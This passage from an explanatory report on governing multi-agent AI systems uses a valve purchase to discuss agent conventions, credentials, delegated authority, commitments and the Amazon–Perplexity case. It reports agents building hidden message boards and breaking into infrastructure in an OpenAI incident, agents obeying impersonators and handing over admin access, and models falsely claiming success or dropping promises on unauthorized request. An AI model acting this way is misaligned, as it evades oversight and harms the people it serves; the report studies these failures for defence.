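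Controlled experiments can show how shared behaviour develops without a leader, although the tasks are much simpler. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired two agents at random from a group of 24 to play a naming game. Each agent picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if its partner picked the same letter and losing 50 otherwise. Agents remembered only their last five interactions, and the instructions did not mention a larger group.

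With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by round 15, while the oldest model took longer. In a version with two letters, an agent running Llama 3.1 repeated its choice 99.4% of the time after a first success and switched 97.3% of the time after a first failure. Such simple reactions can spread a convention through a group even when no agent knows the group exists.

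Groups also favoured particular letters when individual agents had shown no preference beforehand. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed this. The researchers then added agents that always chose a rival letter. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn an established convention, depending on the model and the letter.

The number of contacts those agents have also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents with behaviour extracted from four models and gave some agents many more contacts than others. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 35% when they had the fewest contacts, 16% when the researchers placed them at random and 3% when they had the most contacts. If this carries over to real deployments, an organization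 should watch its best-connected agents most closely, whether or not they have senior roles.

Agents can even develop roles without exchanging messages. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not see each other's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Some agents need to change their numbers while others keep theirs, because the group misses the target if all of them react identically. If the total is 40, the target is 45 and every agent adds one, the total jumps to 50. If every agent then subtracts one, it falls back to 40.

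Riedl gave 200 groups of agents only the rules, another 200 a different personality for each agent, and the last 200 both personalities and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. The last set developed the most stable and complementary roles. But success rates did not differ significantly among the three sets, so clearer roles alone did not make a group more successful. The experiment also suggests that blocking messages does not prevent coordination among agents that respond to the same feedback, such as purchasing agents that all watch one market price.

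These experiments provide little evidence about which conventions would arise in a production system. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) points out that the naming game's designers rewarded agents for agreeing, and that such rewards are known to produce conventions. A purchasing agent might instead have an instruction to get a good deal and a trained tendency to help the supplier's agent, with no score for either. The naming game can't show which of these would prevail across many such agents.

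The OpenAI incident is better evidence that capable agents can organize themselves during real work, but it does not show how often they would do so in a business, because the agents faced impossible tasks and ran with reduced safeguards. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. Those tests measured break-ins, so the effect on unauthorized contact between agents could be smaller.

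### What an organization should write down

OpenAI's staff also lacked clear rules. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know the board existed. Their repairs happened to erase it, and by July 8 the agents had built another.

A written policy should state whom each agent may contact, whose assignments it accepts and who can stop it. The policy needs to list these permissions separately, because an agent that may ask another a question may not necessarily assign it work. For the valve purchase, the manufacturer might write the following.

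| Agents | Contact | Assigning work | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent and data-sheet agent | Through the manufacturer's task system | The purchasing agent assigns comparisons of data sheets | The purchasing agent can cancel a comparison, and the staff member on duty can stop both agents |
| Purchasing agent and sales agent | Only through the channel in the supply agreement | Neither assigns work, and each can refuse a request | Each firm stops its own agent, and either can close the channel |
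| Purchasing agent and carrier's agent | Freight bookings only | Neither assigns work beyond an agreed booking | Each firm stops its own agent, and either can close the channel |
| Data-sheet agent and any outside agent | None | None | The manufacturer blocks the connection |
| Purchasing agent and any unlisted agent | None until staff approve it | None | The manufacturer blocks the connection |

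The policy should also state that a message from a peer can never widen an agent's permissions. If the sales agent writes "GO", the purchasing agent may do only what it was already permitted to do. An agent that finds messages from unknown agents, for instance in a shared folder, should report them and not reply. The list of possible channels should include shared folders, ticket systems and calendars, even if nobody installed them for agents to communicate.

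For anything that several agents can change, the policy should name an owner and a deputy, and set a minimum time for objections. Forty seconds is too short if a person may need to object. A HOLD should expire or pass to a human after a set time, so that one faulty agent can't block the others indefinitely.

Agents need somewhere to report a problem. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human or reporting other agents' behaviour, and none of those agents did so. Some agents reasoned that reporting was outside their task, while others saw no way to do it. A few posted about the problem on the message board as if it were the responsible authority. The manufacturer can at least give its agents a reporting tool and tell them when to use it.

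Stopping an agent and restarting it should require separate decisions, so that someone checks the cause before work resumes. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can make each decision. For its most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the incident's average rate, agents would post nearly 300 messages and files in that time. Software should therefore pause the most dangerous activity immediately and let people decide whether to resume it. The manufacturer can close its end of the channel with the supplier at once, but it needs the name and number of someone at the supplier who can stop the sales agent.

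OpenAI says it is training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, but the manufacturer should also enforce the table through its network and access controls. It should regularly compare the table with the record of which agents have actually been in contact. If the data-sheet agent has been exchanging messages with an unlisted agent, staff should close the route first and then find out whether the exchange was useful.

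## Proving whom an agent acts for and limiting its authority

A list of permitted contacts works only if the manufacturer's systems can verify who sent each message. A fraudster can copy the supplier's agent card, change the address on it and offer the valves for $41 each. To reject that offer, the purchasing agent has to check whom the other agent acts for. It also has to check what that agent may agree to, since even a genuine agent of the supplier may not be allowed to offer a discount.

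### Tying an agent to its principal

Digital signatures can establish whom an agent acts for. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. A credential is a statement signed in this way. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, has a common format called verifiable credentials. An issuer signs the credential, a holder presents it and a verifier checks it. The valve purchase could work as follows.

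1. The supplier creates a pair of keys. It shows an issuer, such as a bank or an industry registry, that it is a registered company and controls the keys.
2. The issuer signs a credential that links the public key to the company's legal name and gives an expiry date.
3. The supplier creates a second pair of keys for its sales agent. Using its own private key, it signs a credential stating that this agent sells valves on its behalf.
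4. The sales agent presents both credentials. The purchasing agent checks the supplier's signature on one and the issuer's signature on the other. This links the agent to the company, and the company to an issuer that the manufacturer already trusts.
5. The purchasing agent sends a random number, and the sales agent signs it with its private key. A thief who had only copied the credentials could not do this.
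6. The purchasing agent checks that both credentials are still valid.

A signed agent card can replace the credential in step 3. Without the issuer's credential, the manufacturer can rely only on the card's web domain. That may be enough if the supply contract lists the supplier's domain. A stranger's domain proves little, because anyone can register one. Xiong and colleagues list how to validate agent cards at scale among A2A's open questions.

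Proving an agent's authority can reveal too much. If the purchasing agent shows the sales agent a credential with a $20,000 limit, the sales agent learns that it can ask for $50 a valve. The manufacturer's order system could more safely sign a statement that covers one order at the agreed price. This would show the supplier that the order is genuine without revealing what the manufacturer would have paid.

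### Withdrawing a credential

The supplier may have to revoke a credential before it expires, for instance if an intruder steals the sales agent's private key. A single issuer can do this fairly simply by marking the credential as revoked on a public list that every verifier consults. A verifier that relies on last night's copy of the list will accept the stolen key until it fetches a new copy. A verifier that asks the issuer about each credential gets fresher answers, but the issuer then learns who is dealing with whom. The World Wide Web Consortium's format for status lists reduces this leak by packing the status of at least 131,072 credentials into one file, so the issuer can't tell which one the verifier is checking.

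If agents carry credentials from dozens of issuers, the manufacturer has to find each issuer's list and decide whether to trust it. It also needs a rule for when a list is unreachable. Accepting the credential anyway would let an attacker use a stolen key by taking the list offline, while refusing it would make the manufacturer's purchases depend on other organizations' servers.

Some agents have no issuer and publish their own keys, as agents did on the message board in the OpenAI incident. The owner can sign an announcement that a key is no longer valid, but a thief with the same private key can sign an announcement that it is still valid, and both signatures will pass the check. Somebody outside the dispute then has to decide who the rightful owner is, which is a central issuer's job. The owner can prepare for this by naming in advance a second key that is stored offline and can revoke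 the first, but this fails if the owner loses the second key too.

Short-lived credentials reduce the need for revocation. If a credential expires after an hour, a thief can use it for at most an hour, and the issuer can withdraw it by declining to renew it. But the issuer must be online whenever the agents work.

### One party posing as many

Signatures also don't show that two agents act for different principals. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Suppose the purchasing agent collects quotes from ten supplier agents it doesn't know, and nine of them belong to one firm. Those nine quote between $49 and $52, so the only independent quote, $42, looks like a mistake or a sign of poor quality. A firm can also have its false identities praise each other in a reputation system, or use them to evade a limit on requests per participant.

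In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur showed that Sybil attacks are always possible in a large network without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. Examples of these assumptions are that all participants have about the same computing power and that verifiers test every identity at once.

Defences therefore rely on an issuer or make each identity expensive. A marketplace could require every agent's credential to lead back to a registered company, and then count companies instead of agents. A firm with 1,000 agents would count as one participant, and everyone could see this, unlike on Moltbook. But companies are also cheap. If registration costs $100, an attacker can set up nine for $900. Getting the manufacturer to pay $49 instead of $42 brings in an extra $2,800 on a single order, and the attacker can use the same companies again next month.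 An issuer that also records each company's ultimate owners would catch more of these attacks, but would have to collect more information about honest participants.

The manufacturer can protect itself more easily by instructing its agent not to treat agreement among strangers as evidence. Past invoices and a quote from one known supplier are better evidence of a valve's price than the claims of nine new agents.

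### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

Credentials protect a principal only if the principal's agent uses them to decide whose instructions to follow. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave several agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file storage and the ability to run commands on a computer. Over two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes normally and sometimes trying to make them fail. The paper describes 11 cases.

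In one case, people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, move files and hand over email records. The agents complied with most requests that did not look plainly harmful. In another, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent noticed in its existing channel that the underlying account was different and refused the researcher's requests. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent accepted them as its owner, deleted its own memory files on request and handed over administrative access.

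The 11 cases can't show how often agents make such mistakes, because the researchers were looking for failures and chose instructive ones. But the impersonation case is a good argument against leaving identity checks to the model. The agent compared accounts in one channel but relied on the name in the other. Ordinary software could compare the account's identifier with the owner's every time.

The manufacturer's harness should therefore label each message with its verified sender before the model reads it, and accept changes to the agent's instructions only from authorized staff. If the sales agent writes "Your manager has raised your limit", the purchasing agent should look up the limit in the manufacturer's own system.

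### How authority gets lost between agents

Most online services grant access to software through OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users allow an app to do things like read their calendar. When the user clicks "Allow", the app receives a token, which it presents with every request. The token's scope defines what the app may do. An article on delegation from the technology publisher O'Reilly points out that this design assumes one person and one app. The design does not cover cases where agent A receives a token and passes part of the work to agent B, which then starts agent C.

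In the valve purchase, A could be the purchasing agent, with a token that lets it place orders and pay invoices of up to $20,000. It asks the carrier's agent (B) to arrange delivery, which asks a local haulier's agent (C) to collect the pallets. If A's token is passed down the chain, the haulier's agent can pay invoices of up to $20,000 when it only needs to book a truck. The manufacturer's payment system also can't identify which of the three agents is using the token. If A keeps the token and the other two work under their own accounts, neither has too much power, but nothing in the haulier's records connects the booking to a decision by the manufacturer.

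O'Reilly's examples show that the same thing can happen inside one company. A finance assistant with access to customer transactions asks another agent to summarize them. The second agent now works with customer records that nobody granted it access to. In another example, an agent that is allowed to read quarterly revenue figures passes them to a charting agent, which sends them to an outside service to draw the chart. The figures leave the company even though each agent stays within its task as it understands it.

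These examples are hypothetical, and the article recommends its author's own protocol as a remedy. But the problem is real, because an ordinary OAuth token works for whoever holds it. A 2020 extension called Token Exchange partly fixes this by letting a server trade A's token for a narrower one that names B as the acting party and lists earlier actors. However, the earlier actors are listed only for information, and servers are not supposed to base access decisions on them. The server also has to recognize both agents, which is harder when they belong to different firms.

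Agents don't always have to pass authority to one another. In O'Reilly's payment example, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent for a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent, the only one that can move money, to make the transfer. The bookkeeping agent needs to verify that the payer's request came from an authorized payer, and the banking agent needs to verify that the transfer request came from an authorized bookkeeper.

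This keeps power away from the agents in the middle of the chain but still requires a lot of trust in them. If a forged invoice fools the bookkeeping agent, the banking agent receives a request from an authorized bookkeeper and pays. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program into using its own. To catch the forgery, the banking agent would need to check the payer's signed approval of the amount and recipient, so the agents must pass at least this evidence of authority along the chain, even if they don't pass on the authority itself.

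### Narrowing, expiry and cascading revocation

An agent that passes on authority should pass on less than it has. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, calls this attenuation. It recommends limiting a delegation, including its duration, to the minimum that its purpose requires. Suppose the purchasing agent lets the carrier's agent spend up to $600 on freight from the manufacturer's account within 48 hours. The carrier's agent needs a haulier for the last few miles, so it authorizes the haulier's agent to spend up to $200 on freight within 24 hours. The haulier's agent can't use that authority to buy anything else, such as valves.

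An agent can narrow a token's authority without asking anyone if the token is a macaroon, a design introduced in *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014). The issuer uses a secret key to compute a code from the token's identifier. To add a restriction, the holder computes a new code from the old code and the text of the restriction. The holder then passes on the restrictions with only the newest code.

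- code 1 = H(code 0, "freight only, up to $600, 48 hours")
- code 2 = H(code 1, "up to $200, 24 hours")

H is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The haulier's agent receives code 2 and can't work back to code 1, so it can't remove the second restriction. The issuer knows the secret key, so it can recompute each code in turn, and it refuses any request that violates a restriction. But anyone who holds the token can add a restriction, and the codes do not record who did. If the manufacturer wants a record of who delegated to whom, each agent has to sign its own step.

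Narrowing each grant does not limit the total. If the carrier's agent has a $600 limit, it could authorize three hauliers to spend $600 each, allowing $1,800 in total even though each grant is within the limit. Someone has to keep a running total where the money is spent, or the rules must cap the sum of all grants under one authority at $600.

*Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a central registry for all grants. The registry rejects any grant that includes an action the grantor may not take. For each accepted grant, the registry records the grant above it, the issuer, the permitted actions, the time and the item of work covered. These records form a tree. When someone revokes a grant with the cascade option, the system finds and revokes every grant below it in one step, so the person who revokes the purchasing agent's authority doesn't need to know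 which agents that agent has delegated to.

The registry gives the manufacturer a delegation record that macaroons lack, and it can cut off one branch of the tree without affecting the others. But every participant must use the same registry and compatible enforcement software. One company can arrange this for its own agents, and a platform can require it of its members. Two firms that trade occasionally probably won't do it.

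Narrowing stops an agent from using permissions it never received, but a carrier's agent that has received a false delivery address could still spend an authorized $600 on sending the valves there. Sato's further claim that narrowing structurally prevents the confused deputy problem is therefore too strong. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and not a standard. This version was due to expire in late November 2026.

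### Limits that another firm has to enforce

Within its own systems, the manufacturer both sets the limits and runs the software that enforces them. If the data-sheet agent tries to place an order, the order system rejects it, whatever the agent's reasons. But once the carrier's agent receives authority to book freight, the carrier's software checks the limits. The manufacturer can write a $600 limit into the credential but can't make the carrier's booking system enforce it.

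The carrier can promise to apply the limit. A useful promise would be specific enough to test: the booking system will add up all charges under the credential, reject any that brings the total above $600, stop after 48 hours and return a signed receipt for each booking. The manufacturer decides whether to rely on this promise based on the contract and the carrier's past behavior. Afterwards it compares the receipts with the invoice. If the carrier breaks the promise, it may lose future business or face a claim, but by then its agent may have booked $900 of freight.

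Even a carrier that means to keep the promise may interpret it differently from the manufacturer. The manufacturer might intend $600 to include the fuel surcharge, while the carrier's system adds the surcharge afterwards. Bucci and Lu want the terms of a delegation to travel with it and the organizations involved to agree on how to interpret them. A system that can't confirm an action is authorized should refuse it, even during a network outage.

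The manufacturer can limit spending without relying on the carrier's promise by giving the carrier's agent a virtual payment card with a $600 limit that expires after 48 hours. The manufacturer's bank enforces both limits, and a carrier that books more has to ask for the difference. The manufacturer can't limit the use of confidential data in the same way. If the carrier's agent needs the manufacturer's delivery schedule, the manufacturer can revoke its access later but can't make the carrier delete what the agent has already copied.

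### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed credentials to show that a buyer authorized an agent's purchase. In the September 2025 version, a buyer who won't be present for the purchase signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as the goods, a maximum price and a deadline. When the agent finds a suitable offer, the merchant signs a cart mandate listing the exact goods and price. A buyer who is present signs the cart mandate too. The bank and the card network then receive a payment mandate, which shows that an agent took part and whether a person was present.

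If the buyer later disputes the purchase, the parties can compare the signed cart with the signed conditions. This comparison can reveal only violations of conditions that were written down. An intent mandate for "400 valves at up to $50 each" rules out an order for 4,000 valves, but it doesn't rule out 400 valves with the wrong pressure rating unless it specifies the rating.

Card networks have built their own schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent and to limits the cardholder sets. Under the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa announced in October 2025, a shopping agent signs its requests to a merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature against a key registered with Visa. The merchant can then tell an approved shopping agent from a program that is only copying the site.

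In these schemes the card network acts as the central issuer that open environments lack. It can refuse to enrol an agent, withdraw its key or decline its payment, and it already has procedures for disputed charges. This is an advantage over a protocol that leaves strangers to verify each other. But the networks designed the schemes mainly for shoppers who pay by card. If the manufacturer buys on account and pays an invoice 30 days later, a card network can't check the purchase when the agents agree on it.

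### When a limit changes after the check

Even a well-designed credential can go out of date. Suppose the purchasing agent looks up its limit for the valves at 9 a.m., finds that it is $20,000 and starts to negotiate. At noon a manager cuts the limit to $18,000, or $45 each. The agent does not check again, and at 2 p.m. it accepts a price of $46 each and places an order for $18,400, which is $400 over the new limit.

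The agent's only check was correct at the time. Bucci and Lu warn about this problem, because systems that check authority only at the start of a session may act on authority that no longer exists. The manufacturer could fix this in several ways.

| Remedy | Effect on the $18,400 order | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Check the limit when the agent places the order | The order system refuses, and the agent can go back and ask for $45 | The agent can't buy anything while the system that stores the limit is down |
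| Issue credentials that last one hour | The agent has to renew by 1 p.m. at the latest and receives the new limit | An order between noon and the renewal could still exceed the limit |
| Revoke the old credential at noon | The agent can't order until it has a new credential | Every system that accepts the credential has to learn of the revocation in time |
| Cap payments at the bank | The bank refuses to pay more than $18,000 | The supplier may already have accepted the order and shipped the valves |
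| Have a person approve the final order | The manager notices the price | The agent has to wait, and the person may approve without looking |

Checking when the agent places the order looks best here, since one more lookup is a small burden for an $18,400 order. An agent that makes thousands of tiny purchases might do better with short-lived credentials. A cap at the bank is useful in either case because it still works if the order system fails, but it acts too late to be the only safeguard.

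No check removes the problem entirely. As Bucci and Lu point out, a principal can revoke authority while an agent is using it, so the rules should state in advance whether an action already under way may finish. Inside the manufacturer, the order system can process orders and changes to limits in a single queue, so every order clearly comes before or after the cut. The supplier has no access to that queue. Whether an unauthorized order binds the manufacturer is a separate question.

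Cascading revocation can also do more than the manager wants. Suppose the manager only wants to pay less for the valves. If the freight authority derives from the same credential as the valve limit, revoking that credential at noon also ends the freight authority. Separate credentials for valves and freight avoid this. But if the manager cancels the whole purchase, the freight authority should end too. Otherwise the carrier's agent can keep booking trucks for the canceled valves for the rest of the 48 hours. The manufacturer therefore needs to record which grants depend on the whole purchase and which only on one of its limits.

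### Permission to enter another party's system

A principal's permission to act does not give an agent permission to use somebody else's website. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, filed in November 2025, is about this distinction. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that shops in a customer's password-protected Amazon account when the customer tells it to. Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and violated the site's terms of service.

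In its statement on the dispute, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. Perplexity replied that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", according to Customer Experience Dive. Both comparisons are reasonable, because a customer may send an assistant to a shop and the shopkeeper may ask the assistant to leave.

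Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on March 9, 2026, district court judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. Amazon had told Perplexity to stop, and the judge reasoned that the customers' permission did not replace Amazon's. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

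On August 4 the Ninth Circuit overturned the order, holding that the customer, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers in the legal sense. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains how much this depended on the software's design. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for the next step, which the customer's computer carries out on Amazon's site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. In the older Facebook case that the district court had relied on, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform without first passing through a user's computer.

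The court also rejected the idea that the assistant itself could be the one entering Amazon's system, writing that it "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak because it was mostly claims that the assistant might not pick the best product or price.

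The ruling covers only the two anti-hacking laws, and only the likelihood that Amazon would win on the evidence so far. An agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly, could lead to a different result. The judges left open contract and tort claims, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what happens to the customers, whom Amazon might now pursue instead of Perplexity. He sees a tradeoff between website operators' need to keep out hostile traffic and the risk that, if every site can attach legal penalties to its terms, people could incur serious liability just by failing to read them.

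The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, Constantin (2026) reported on September 21 in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can show that those servers contacted its site directly, it would undermine a fact on which the August ruling rests.

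Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before. It told users in a notice that access by an unauthorized agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

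The August ruling gives the manufacturer limited reassurance because its purchasing agent probably runs on a server, perhaps a vendor's, and not in a browser on a clerk's computer. If the vendor's servers log in to the supplier's ordering site directly, the vendor is in a weaker position than Perplexity was, and the manufacturer may be breaking the terms it accepted when it opened the account. The manufacturer should ask the supplier for permission to use an agent, keep a copy of the terms, and have the agent identify itself. If the supplier later withdraws permission, the agent should stop using the site, even though it is still authorized to buy valves for the manufacturer.

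A supplier that wants to keep agents out can no longer count on anti-hacking law, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. It can prohibit agents in its terms and block those it recognizes, but an agent that doesn't identify itself may get through. If the supplier admits agents, a login proves only that somebody gave the agent a password, so the supplier should also check that the manufacturer authorized the order before shipping $18,400 worth of valves.

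## Agreeing what messages mean and when they bind

Credentials can prove that an order comes from the manufacturer, but the two firms may still understand the order differently. Suppose their agents agree on 400 valves at $45 each, with "delivery 30 June" and a penalty of $500 for each day of delay. The supplier hands the valves to the carrier on June 30, and they reach the manufacturer on July 3. The supplier takes "delivery" to mean dispatch and considers itself on time, but the manufacturer takes it to mean arrival and claims $1,500 for three days of delay.

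Both meanings are normal in trade. Incoterms, the International Chamber of Commerce's standard delivery terms, include "Free Carrier", under which the seller delivers by handing the goods to the buyer's carrier. They also include "Delivered at Place", under which the seller delivers when the goods reach an agreed destination. The agents could have avoided the dispute by naming one of these terms.

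Reid and colleagues call this kind of misunderstanding a silent failure, because each agent acts on its own interpretation and neither sees an error. A tamper-evident log doesn't help much, since both firms' records contain the same phrase. A dishonest agent could also deliberately choose a word that it expects the other side to misread.

If the firms went to court, the manufacturer would probably have to prove its reading, because it is the one claiming money. In *Frigaliment*, an American case from 1960, a Swiss buyer ordered "chicken" and expected young birds, but the seller shipped older stewing chickens. The judge examined the contract, the negotiations and how the trade used the word, and ruled for the seller because the buyer had not proved the narrower meaning. Lawyers could argue about "delivery" in the same way, but their fees would probably be much more than $1,500.

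### What a message schema catches

A schema lists the fields a message must contain and the kind of value each field accepts. Software checks every message against the schema before an agent acts. If the order form requires a delivery date in year-month-day format, the software catches a missing date, as well as entries like "end of June", June 31, and 06/07, which could mean June 7 or July 6. With a few extra rules, the software can also catch a total that doesn't equal the price times the quantity.

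But June 30 passes the check whether it means dispatch or arrival. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that protocols such as A2A and MCP standardize a message's envelope but not its meaning. In its example, software can read a request to book a flight without error, but part of the request is in ordinary language, and the receiving agent's model has to guess what that part refers to.

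The firms can replace "delivery date" with two fields, one for handover to the carrier and one for arrival at the manufacturer's warehouse. This would settle the valve dispute, but someone has to notice the ambiguity first. "Arrival" could also be ambiguous, meaning either reaching the gate or passing inspection. Since nobody can anticipate every misunderstanding, the firms should start with the terms that affect payment.

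### Defining messages by beliefs or by commitments

Even if both firms take "delivery" to mean arrival, they may disagree about whether "Delivery 30 June" was a promise, an estimate or part of an offer that the manufacturer still had to accept. Researchers were working on this problem in the 1990s, long before agents ran on language models.

KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and its successor FIPA ACL, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, labelled each message with a type, such as "inform" or "request". The labels came from speech act theory, which treats speaking as a way of acting. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) illustrates the theory with a soccer match, where saying "foul" changes the state of the game when the referee does it but not when a player does.

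Both languages defined message types by the participants' beliefs and intentions. Under FIPA ACL, an agent could inform another of something only if it believed the statement and intended the other to believe it too. Suppose the sales agent informs the purchasing agent that its lowest price is $47 when it is really $40. This breaks the rule, but the purchasing agent sees only the message and can't check what the sales agent believes. A standard is of little use between firms with opposed interests if neither can tell whether the other complies. The rule was also awkward for honest agents, because it did not let an agent inform another of something it thought the other already knew. An agent therefore couldn't close a negotiation by repeating the agreed price.

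The computer scientist Munindar Singh and others proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, wrote a commitment as

C(x, y, G, p)

where x is the debtor, who owes something, and y is the creditor, to whom the debtor owes it. G is the group whose rules apply and which can settle disputes between them, and p is the condition that the debtor has to make true. In the valve purchase, x is the supplier, y is the manufacturer, and G consists of the parties to the supply agreement. If p is "400 valves are at the manufacturer's warehouse by June 30", the firms can check it by looking in the warehouse, whatever either agent believed.

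A commitment begins in one way and can end in several:

- **Created:** The sales agent accepts the order, which commits the supplier.
- **Discharged:** The valves arrive on time. A message that says "delivered" is not enough, because it doesn't put any valves in the warehouse.
- **Cancelled:** The supplier withdraws. It has to follow the group's rules, which might require notice or a fee.
- **Released:** The manufacturer no longer needs the valves and lets the supplier off. The group can also do this, for example through an arbiter.

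If none of these endings has happened by the end of June 30, the supplier has broken the commitment. Another supplier can take over as debtor, and the manufacturer can transfer its claim to another buyer if the rules permit.

This notation shows who owes what to whom and who can end the obligation. The firms must write down p, but they could still write "delivery by June 30" there and have the same dispute over whether delivery means dispatch or arrival.

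Agents built on language models often misjudge who may release them from a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as assistants in a simulated company chat. The assistant promised one person that, once a condition was met, it would do something, such as book a room. Later, someone tried to cancel the promise. The assistant was supposed to accept the cancellation only from the person it had promised, or from someone authorized by that person or by company policy.

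With no stated policy, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs after an unauthorized colleague directly cancelled it, compared with 17% when nobody cancelled it. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B tended to make the opposite mistake, keeping the promise in 69% of runs even though the right person had cancelled it. In transcripts, it acknowledged the cancellation and then did the task anyway a few turns later.

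A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel largely fixed gpt-6.1-sol's problem. With the policy, it checked with the right person 98% of the time when someone without authority tried to cancel. The policy did not stop smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises, but keeping a ledger of commitments stopped this in four of the five models tested with a ledger. The same safeguards would also help the supplier. If the carrier's agent tells the sales agent that the manufacturer no longer needs the valves in June, the sales agent should confirm this with the manufacturer.

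### Promises in ordinary language

Agents that run on language models typically write to each other in ordinary language rather than in structured protocols, as *G2CP* (2026) points out. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), software can verify formal messages, while agents that use ordinary language can clear up ambiguities as they go. The purchasing agent can ask whether "delivery" means arrival, but only if it notices that the word is ambiguous.

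The criticism of KQML and FIPA ACL applies in part to A2A. The manufacturer still can't check what the sales agent believes, and even the supplier can't be sure from reading the agent's reasoning. But A2A doesn't define messages by beliefs, so it has no rule that would require checking them. Its weakness is that it doesn't define the force of a message at all, so a reader has to infer from the wording whether "we can do June 30" is a promise.

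Public rules about commitments would address this, and the agents could still negotiate in ordinary language. They could then put the result in a structured order, with a clause in the supply agreement making only that order binding.

Judging whether an agent could keep its promise also doesn't require knowing its beliefs. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." An agent that runs only when the user writes can't do this, as anyone who knows its setup can see. Without tools or any description of their limits, four small open models made impossible promises or falsely reported success in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 4.4%, although it also judged the responses. When a suitable tool was available, every model sometimes made a promise without using it.

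A sales agent could similarly write "I'll tell you if the shipment slips" when nothing will restart it after the conversation. The supplier knows which tools the agent has, so it can check the agent's replies for such promises before sending them. In Tang and colleagues' tests, checking replies and rewriting the flagged ones removed more failures than instructing the agent about its limits, and caused fewer unnecessary refusals. The manufacturer can't see the sales agent's tools, so it should ask how the supplier will send the warning.

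### Contracts made by software

In the United States, two programs can make a contract without a person involved at the time. Every state except New York has adopted a version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person's review. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two such agents can form a contract by interacting, even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7014. Automated transaction contracts* provides that the substantive law governing the contract determines its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made through electronic agents if the law attributes the agent's action to the party the contract would bind.

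These rules answer the objection that no human agreed, but they don't establish that a particular exchange contained an offer and an acceptance, or that "delivery" meant arrival.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in July 2024, sets out more detailed rules (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes an effort to help Commonwealth countries adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL texts.

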